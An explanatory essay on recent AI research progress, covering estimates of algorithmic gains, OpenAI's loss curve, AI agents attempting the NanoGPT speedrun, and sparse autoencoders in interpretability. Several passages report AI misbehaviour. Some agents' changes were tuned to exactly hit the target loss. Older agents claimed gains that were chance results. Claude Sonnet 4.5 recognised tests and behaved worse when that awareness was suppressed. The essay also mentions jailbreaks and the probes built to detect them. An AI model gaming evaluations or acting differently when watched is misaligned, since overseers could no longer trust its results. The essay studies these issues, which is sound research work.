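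Byrnes nevertheless mostly agrees with Gundlach and colleagues about the learning method itself. He estimates that all its improvements since 2018, apart from Chinchilla scaling, add up to less than a factor of 10. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described much faster progress in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements, many worth about 1.2 times, some about 2 and a few about 10, and he guessed that progress was around fourfold a year. Eight gains of 1.2 times would be enough for that if they multiplied fully. Amodei has seen unpublished work, but Byrnes suspects him of double counting. For instance, a company might buy more chips, lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, and then count recovering that efficiency as progress in methods.

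*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the share of small changes could be even lower. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grew with scale. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20, while Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of 2. The essay also argues that larger experiments make better designs easier to recognise. It gives the example of a transformer first invented in 2026, which would beat a well-tuned LSTM by an obvious margin even if it were badly built.

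### How much credit belongs to computing power

When an invention's benefit grows with scale, it is hard to separate the invention's contribution from that of the added computing power. Byrnes imagines a field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger ones until 2025. Its methods would seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, although nobody had invented anything since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

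More recent baselines reduce this problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains this year's model with 3 × 10^25 operations and calculates that last year's methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new methods at last year's 10^25 operations, the gain would have been 2.5 times. Comparing methods a year apart therefore inflates the gain only slightly, whereas an LSTM baseline includes the effects of many years of growth in computing power.

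### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave outsiders a rare view of recent progress by publishing the losses of 13 of the company's models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should use loss, also known as log-perplexity, to compare progress and inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

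If the design stays the same and computation grows at a steady rate, the power law predicts a gradual slowdown, because the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year and so by a smaller amount. An acceleration must therefore have another cause, and one possible cause is faster growth in computation. Under the power law, a sevenfold acceleration requires the logarithm of computation to grow at least seven times as fast. If the computation used in OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing by a factor of 1.5 a year (an invented figure), it would have had to grow by a factor of at least 17 a year instead. That would be hard to sustain, but a company could do it briefly after a long pause.

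gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks there was such a pause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research in a quick series of larger runs. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw treats the pause as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, many small improvements took effect at once and produced a jump in the loss curve that looks like the effect of a redesign.

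The losses of individual models give this explanation some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, while GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach a much lower loss with a larger model well before the acceleration began. But loss fell far below that level with GPT-6.2, so recovery from a pause in scaling may explain only the first part of the drop.

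Some of the change in slope could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small. In 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would have been harder to predict, and the uncorrected losses would hide some progress during the slow period. But that change cannot explain a fall that began in 2026. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include in the training text as one ordinary source of gains. More code would especially help on this test, because the held-out text is code.

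OpenAI's models kept improving during the flat part of the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Forethought's essay calls this training for reasoning probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, but a company that judged its research only by pretraining loss would have missed it.

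OpenAI's published chart plots losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against the computation used for training. If all the models lay on one curve, computation alone could explain the acceleration, but if the newer models lay below the curve of the older ones, better methods or data must have contributed. To tell whether those improvements were small changes or a redesign, someone would also have to retrain the models with individual changes reverted, which only the largest companies can afford to do at that scale.

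## The NanoGPT speedrun, by people and by AI agents

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, run by the researcher Keller Jordan, in which people train a small language model as fast as they can. Anyone who can rent a powerful machine for a few minutes can revert single changes in this model, which few people can afford to do in one as large as OpenAI's. Contestants start from a design with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and train it on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Timing stops when the loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28, at which point the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 4%. Contestants must use these processors and reach this target, but they may change the model's structure, the code and the way the software adjusts the weights.

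Each contestant starts from the previous record's code and publishes the new version. Machines differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the old record on their own machine and claim only the improvement they measure there. *Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) gives an example. The old record officially took 86.10 seconds but took 86.74 on the contestant's machine. The new version took 86.22 on the same machine, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58.

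### Where a 31-fold speedup came from

From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. In April 2026, METR published an analysis in which Manish Shetty, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, sorted the records by where their main ideas came from.

| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | A library of faster attention code | 6.7 |
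| Adapted, with significant changes to existing work | Links between distant layers, from an image network | 3.0 |
| Invented in the speedrun | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 1.6 |

These speedups multiply because each change shortens the remaining time. A change that removes 30% of the time makes training 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast, and two such changes make it about twice as fast. The three factors in the table multiply to 32, which differs from the total of 31 only because of rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the gain, adapted ones for 32% and invented ones for 14%.

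Shetty also graded each record by how hard its idea was to find. "Shallow" changes include upgrading a library or altering one setting, and "moderate" ones take some expertise to adapt. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, and all the deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5.

The speedrun is strong evidence that redesigns aren't the only changes that matter. The average record made training 4.6% faster, and together the records produced a 31-fold speedup. Contestants were still finding small improvements in the spring of 2026. From January 2025 onwards, they more than halved the remaining training time, and no single record in that period contributed more than 8%.

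The results do not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who credited most progress since 2012 to the transformer. The speedrun began with a transformer, and its runs train only small models, so they cannot show gains that grow with scale.

A shallow record can also depend on someone else's deep idea. Record 12 made training 30% faster by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated new tool for writing attention code that the contestant mostly had to adopt. The speedrun therefore shows how much a team can gain by collecting good ideas from elsewhere, which works only while others keep producing them. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, but a third of the later ones were, as contestants caught up with published research.

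### How Muon works

Muon is the best example of a conceptual advance that came out of a tuning contest. It is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. For each matrix of weights W, backpropagation produces a gradient G, a matrix of the same shape that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Muon first adds G to a fading sum of earlier gradients:

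M ← μM + G

Here μ is a number slightly below 1. Changes that many batches call for build up in M, while random ones tend to cancel.

A matrix like M combines several directions of change, and its singular values measure how strong each direction is. A few are usually much stronger than the rest, so a step along M would mostly repeat the same few changes. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, which allows the network to learn from the weak ones too. If O is the equalised matrix and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the update is

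W ← W − ηO

Computing the singular values directly at every step would be slow. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications, the operation that graphics processors do best. It divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round changes a singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ without changing the directions. For example, with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 and then 1.00. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00, so the two directions are equally strong after five rounds.

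Muon's equalisation step has a precedent in Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer that also rescales the directions in each matrix, using statistics accumulated from past gradients. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out that Shampoo without this accumulation produces exactly the equalised matrix. Jordan and his collaborators, who included Bernstein and Newhouse, combined this equalisation with momentum and a fast iteration to make Muon, which set the third record. Shetty's word "invented" is fair for the working method, but the contestants did not find it by blindly changing settings.

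Contestants could easily tell whether a new optimizer helped. A training run took well under an hour, so they could retune the other settings around the optimizer many times in a day and compare training times. Muon beat the existing optimizer the first time it appeared in the records, but the records don't cover early private versions, which may have done worse.

Muon had a modest effect on the contest, since all the deeper ideas together gave a factor of 1.5. Its main value was in training larger models. According to METR, developers later used it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Its developer, Moonshot, had to adjust the size of Muon's updates and add a penalty on large weights before the method worked well at scale. The speedrun thus helped produce a method for training some of the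 largest models, although many of its other records exploit details that probably matter only for very small ones.

### What an invention costs

METR estimated that contestants had spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun by April 2026, worth roughly $250,000 at a junior AI researcher's salary. Since early 2025, each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours, or $2,500, and this cost had stayed surprisingly steady.

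The study also found that an invented change took about eight times as many hours of work per 1% gain as an imported one. This comparison is weak because a language model estimated the hours from each record's code and discussion, and it had been told in its instructions that inventions require more exploration than imports. Some of the difference may come from those instructions.

Interviews with two leading contestants do not show the same gap. One spent about 16 hours adapting a published method to the contest, for a gain of 0.3%. Inventing Paired Head Attention took about 28 hours and gained 3.1%. Its inventor tried around 30 ideas over three days of a Christmas break, and most of them failed. One contestant said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. Six records are too few to show that inventing takes less work for the same gain, and the 16 hours don't include the original researchers'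 work on the published method. But the records suggest that a contestant with a fast test can try unusual ideas without giving up much ordinary progress.

### The first records by AI agents

If ideas are the bottleneck, AI agents might help by producing more of them. An agent is a language model that can write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to the speedrun, even when given detailed descriptions of them.

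By March 2026, four speedrun records credited an agent along with a human. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none as inventions, but warned against reading much into this. If agents invented new methods in a third of their records, as other recent contestants did, there would still be a 20% chance of no inventions among four. Nobody reported how many failed attempts came before these records or how much the humans steered the agents.

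Agents may also reproduce an answer from their training. When METR started some agents from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that contestants had found after that date. METR therefore based its main results on a record from March 2026, after checking that none of the agents seemed to have learned about later records in training.

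From that starting point, each agent could spend up to about $10,000 on computing. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. At METR's estimated rate, people would have made it about 4% faster for the same money. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The models had tried many variants and kept the ones that did well by chance, which also produces false successes in A/B tests.

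The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two stronger agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The idea he called "the coolest" was a faster way for GPT-5.5's program to load text, which the agent found by timing the steps of a run. Other changes worked only because they were fitted to the exact target loss. For instance, one program stopped updating much of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

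Intology, a company that makes research agents, built a test called NanoGPT-Bench from the same contest. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that agents with about 2.7 days, eight graphics processors and no internet access made less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months. Intology has a stake in the results, since its own agent Locus shares the credit for one of the four records, but METR's results support the same conclusion.

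### Ten thousand runs

Prime Intellect, a company that also develops tools for AI research agents, gave AI agents more resources. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a separate track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps. After about 10,000 runs, Opus 4.7 reached it in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

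This 2% improvement depended heavily on people. The agents could read the contestants' published code and proposals, and Opus built its best recipe around a variant of Muon that a human contestant had just proposed. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent that had stopped.

In one phase, the agents could test an idea only if it passed a novelty check. They wrote many proposals, but none improved on the baseline. This is the clearest evidence from the spring that agents could combine known methods but not invent useful ones. Still, it was a single trial with two agents, and most human inventions fail too.

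The agents may have missed some good ideas because they did not always retune basic settings, such as the learning rate, before rejecting a new optimizer. The team that dropped a new method without tuning it made the same mistake. In the first phase, the agents gave up on Shampoo and a related optimizer called SOAP, which Prime Intellect thought they might have dismissed too soon. In the last phase, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the network. Some of the inventions they rejected may also have been better than they looked, in which case part of the problem was that the agents failed to recognize good ideas.

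The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them try removing each one and retune some settings, Opus's record improved by about 20 steps, because several additions had become harmful.

### Larger gains from newer agents

The small gains of the spring soon became out of date. In August 2026, Prime Intellect reported on 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a Muon recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest record claim on the public leaderboard was 2,600. Progress is the share of that gap which an agent closes:

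(3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable was also first after 24 hours, with 3,010 steps, so differences in working time do not explain its lead. The order of models with similar results is less certain, because two runs of the same model finished about 54 steps apart after a day. GPT-5.5 had reached about 2,950 steps in the spring, when it had more time and could read other contestants' work. Its much weaker result here suggests that it had relied heavily on that work.

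According to Prime Intellect, the models mostly found similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models rejected a family of methods after one bad run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that an idea did not work. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. A search in the NK model can leave a local optimum in the same way.

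Fable therefore escaped some local optima without a new conceptual idea. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and thought the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. It could not tell whether this reflected a limit of the models or of the contest.

Agents have kept improving since then. In November 2026, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily checked results, mainly because it performed strongly on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

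### Do human experts invent more?

Comparing models with people in the same setting helps separate the models' limits from those of the setting. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 20 models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so programming skill mattered less. Each participant had one graphics processor for up to 40 hours of computing over at most five days.

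The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach some score, the model would typically need about 17. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times, because results differed greatly between problems. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

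Jaffe and Sherburn then had a model with web access search the literature and sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality.

- "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe and adjusted its settings.
- "Composed" submissions combined published components in a new way.
- "Modified" submissions changed the structure of a published component.
- "Invented" submissions contained a structural component that did not exist in the literature.

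None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs. The spring finding that agents did not invent new methods therefore still held in October 2026, for much stronger models and a wider range of problems. But submissions that modified a component, which made up at most one in 30 for each model before GPT-5.6 Sol, became more common in later models. Runs with more composed and modified submissions also tended to be more efficient, while simple tuning was most common in the weakest runs.

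The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. This makes it much harder to blame the models alone for the missing inventions. An expert or AI agent with five days and a fixed score to improve has good reason to combine methods that already work.

However, the result does not show that agents invent as often as people. The AI agents produced no inventions in 540 submissions, so if those submissions were independent, their rate is below about 0.6% per submission, with 95% confidence. The experts made only about two dozen submissions, so their rate could be as high as about 12% even though they also produced none. The speedrun's human inventions came from a contest that had run for almost two years, in which contestants could spend weeks on an idea and return to it after it failed.

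TasteVal's problems were also unusually easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who could see their scores. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. But a new research direction often lacks an agreed score, and an agent that has to build its own can work on improving the wrong thing.

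## Sparse autoencoders in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. They had no agreed score for this, because nobody has a list of correct answers. From 2023 to early 2025, many of them worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged new versions mainly by two automatic metrics. When they tested SAEs on practical tasks, simpler methods usually did better.

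Alignment researchers want to look inside models because a model may behave well for bad reasons, such as recognising that it is being tested. Amodei adds that developers can find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, only by trying prompts. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

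A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. The obvious way to read them is one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He also recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 when Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

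The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. This gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others, whose totals are −0.5. If the first two features are present together, the network reads each at half its strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features rarely occur together, but the first neuron responds to all three features.

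### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo this packing. It is a small second network that researchers train on activations from the first. Given a token's activations h, the SAE computes a strength fᵢ for each of its features, usually many more than there are neurons, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts e, b, c and d, while keeping every direction d at length 1, to reduce

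loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the features together contain the information in the original activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to describe each token with few features. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly by using one feature for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values, which would reveal nothing new about the model. Minimizing the penalty alone would switch every feature off. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

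Researchers or a language model then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label the feature. In autumn 2023, two groups showed that many features of small language models could be interpreted this way, and Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* led much of the field to work on sparse autoencoders. In May 2024, Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased that feature's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

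But neither term of the loss measures whether a person can understand a feature, or whether the network itself uses it.

### New versions and better scores

The first improvements dealt with a side effect of the sparsity penalty, which removes weak features, as intended, but also makes strong ones too weak. Suppose a single feature should have strength a. The SAE's estimate f minimises (a − f)² + λf, so f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a true strength of 10 becomes 9 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.

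Google DeepMind's gated SAE, from April 2024, determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first step. OpenAI's TopK SAE, from June, drops the penalty and keeps the k strongest features for each token. DeepMind's JumpReLU SAE, from July, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged. All three were designed to lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features. Researchers could measure this without labels or human judgement, which made SAE research a typical case of iterate-and-measure.

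A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction can make features harder to understand. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Normally both must be active to represent "short". But if the direction for "short" also includes the first-letter information, that feature alone gives an equally good reconstruction. The sparsity penalty favors this solution, but the feature for words starting with S then fails to activate on "short". Researchers call this feature absorption.

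The Matryoshka SAE, from late 2024, reduces absorption by training nested sets of features. The smallest set must reconstruct the activations by itself, as must each larger set that contains it, so general features have to remain useful without the specific ones. This slightly worsened the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The change to the loss was fairly small, so using that trade-off as a proxy for feature quality could mislead researchers even when they were comparing close variants of the same design.

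JumpReLU training penalises the average number of active features, so one feature that responds to half of all tokens incurs the same penalty as 50 features that each respond to 1%. Very frequent features were often impossible to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency, which would total 0.25 for the single feature and 0.005 for the 50 rarer ones. This removed most of the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

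Some researchers doubted the scores early on. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was hard to see in papers because they reported the rise in loss on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0 but undoes much more training. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that researchers did not know how to evaluate the quality of SAEs.

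### Tests against simple methods

In early 2025, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues introduced SAEBench, which scores SAEs on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. They trained more than 200 SAEs of different types and found that gains on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. The Matryoshka design was much better than the others at separating concepts, and its lead grew with the size of the SAE.

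SAEBench mostly compared SAEs with each other. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, compared them with simple alternatives on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect a concept in a text. The simplest good method subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, then measures how far a new text's activations point in that direction. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.70 for SAEs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other task was steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a concept. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instructions and read well. SAEs scored 0.17, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

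The detection result is partly due to the feature labels. AxBench normally chose an SAE feature by its automatic label, and using labelled examples instead closed most of the gap. The SAEs often contained a usable feature that choosing by label missed.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, observed that earlier successes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were each based on a single example, with comparisons of varying quality. They tested SAEs on 113 classification datasets. The standard method is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, using weights learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with a few SAE features. Ordinary probes did better on average in every condition tested, although the conditions were chosen because they should favour SAEs, such as having few examples, wrong labels or a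 change in the type of text. SAE probes did better on some datasets. To test whether this made them useful, Kantamneni and colleagues added them to a set of ordinary methods and let the software choose among them. The larger set was not consistently better than the ordinary methods alone.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how researchers who wanted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to outperform other methods repeatedly saw promising results disappear once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

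In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar result. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to recognise when a user wants to do harm, including when the prompt contains a jailbreak. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were absent from the training set. The team expected SAE probes to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

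The linear probe generalised better than the SAE probes. It was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts, scoring above 0.999 on the measure that AxBench used for detection. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set, and one on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for generalising. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

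DeepMind's team later became less sure that a perfect SAE would do best on this test, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. No single task could settle whether SAEs were useful. But several groups had found the same result on different tasks, and the team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

About 16 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and these tests. Linear probes are older than SAEs, so researchers could have compared the two much sooner, although outside groups had few good SAEs to test until DeepMind released a large collection in summer 2024. Measuring SAEs against a rival method on a task that mattered exposed the weakness fairly quickly, which another year of work on the original trade-off would not have done.

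### Finding concepts nobody has named

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know what to look for. Defenders of SAEs respond to the negative results by pointing out that an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had thought of. In DeepMind's own project, for example, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this difference before training its final probes, so an SAE contributed to some of the linear probe's success. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws in a dataset without SAEs, by looking at which ordinary texts made a linear probe respond most.

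Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 built on SAEs. Researchers replaced parts of a model with components similar to SAEs and traced how features affect each other from layer to layer. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it writes the second line of a couplet. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers used features from a related tool to study why the same model gives wrong answers to people who say they will use the answers for harm. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly without such a statement, but only 48.1% of them correctly with one. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature helped cause the wrong answers.

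An SAE can be less complete when it is used for discovery than when it is used to fully explain a model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. An investigator can still learn from the features an SAE finds, but cannot conclude that a model lacks a concept just because the SAE has no feature for it.

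Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called SAEs valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but described them as unwieldy. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, many of them about grammar or particular words. One remedy was to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model rated the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking a turn out of ten (74% correct, compared with 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often contain exact words.

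### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), DeepMind's team said it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. It argued that researchers should choose a goal that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regretted having judged its 2024 SAE work by reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody could say how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible.

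Its main example was an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers identified a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better here than simple steering, although people had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions.

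Proxy tasks are imperfect measures. The team warns, for example, that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by catching only models that openly write about their plan to lie. It also advises researchers to aim for clear signs of success within two weeks, which could rule out a redesign that needs longer tuning. The team accepts that new architectures take longer, and that undirected research may produce more of the greatest discoveries. A critic commenting on the post asked how Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. Much of the field had tuned SAEs for over a year before the negative results, so they are not an example of a new method that was neglected.

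Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing, and the alternative to printing a few values and guessing. An engineer who knows why a safety method works can also better judge whether it will work on a very different future model.

Gao agrees that the field needs measurement, but he wants it to measure understanding. In one of his tests, researchers write explanations of when features activate, use the explanations to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the model. If the explanations are complete, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of. No small change raises that score, so researchers can't use it to improve their methods step by step.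 He therefore proposes starting with weaker tests and making them stricter over time. He cites OpenAI's work on models trained with very few connections as a sign of progress. His team could explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen units, whereas a 2022 explanation of a similarly simple behaviour in an ordinary model needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. But the new models were small and built to be readable.

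A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that the pragmatic camp already wants a partial but useful understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the pragmatic approach, arguing that if every method must beat simple baselines on a task, the methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they improve understanding. This is a fair warning about discovery tools, because a classification test does not measure their main benefit. It is a less persuasive defence of SAEs on the tasks where their supporters had expected them to win.

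### From features to written explanations

Anthropic's researchers developed a different way to read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives the activations h and writes a short description z. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations as AR(z). Training reduces the average of

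‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the SAE's reconstruction error with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so two copies trained on it from scratch could develop a code that people can't read. The researchers therefore first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalise the copy that writes the text for drifting too far from its starting point. The method accounts for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% after full training.

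The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, the writer may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the text's general theme, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They also tested whether descriptions reflect what the model is doing. In the couplet experiment, now with Claude Opus 4.6, a description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

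They judged the method by a practical test as well as by reconstruction, a kind of test that SAEs lacked during their first year. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the cause more often with the written descriptions than with the baseline tools, even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

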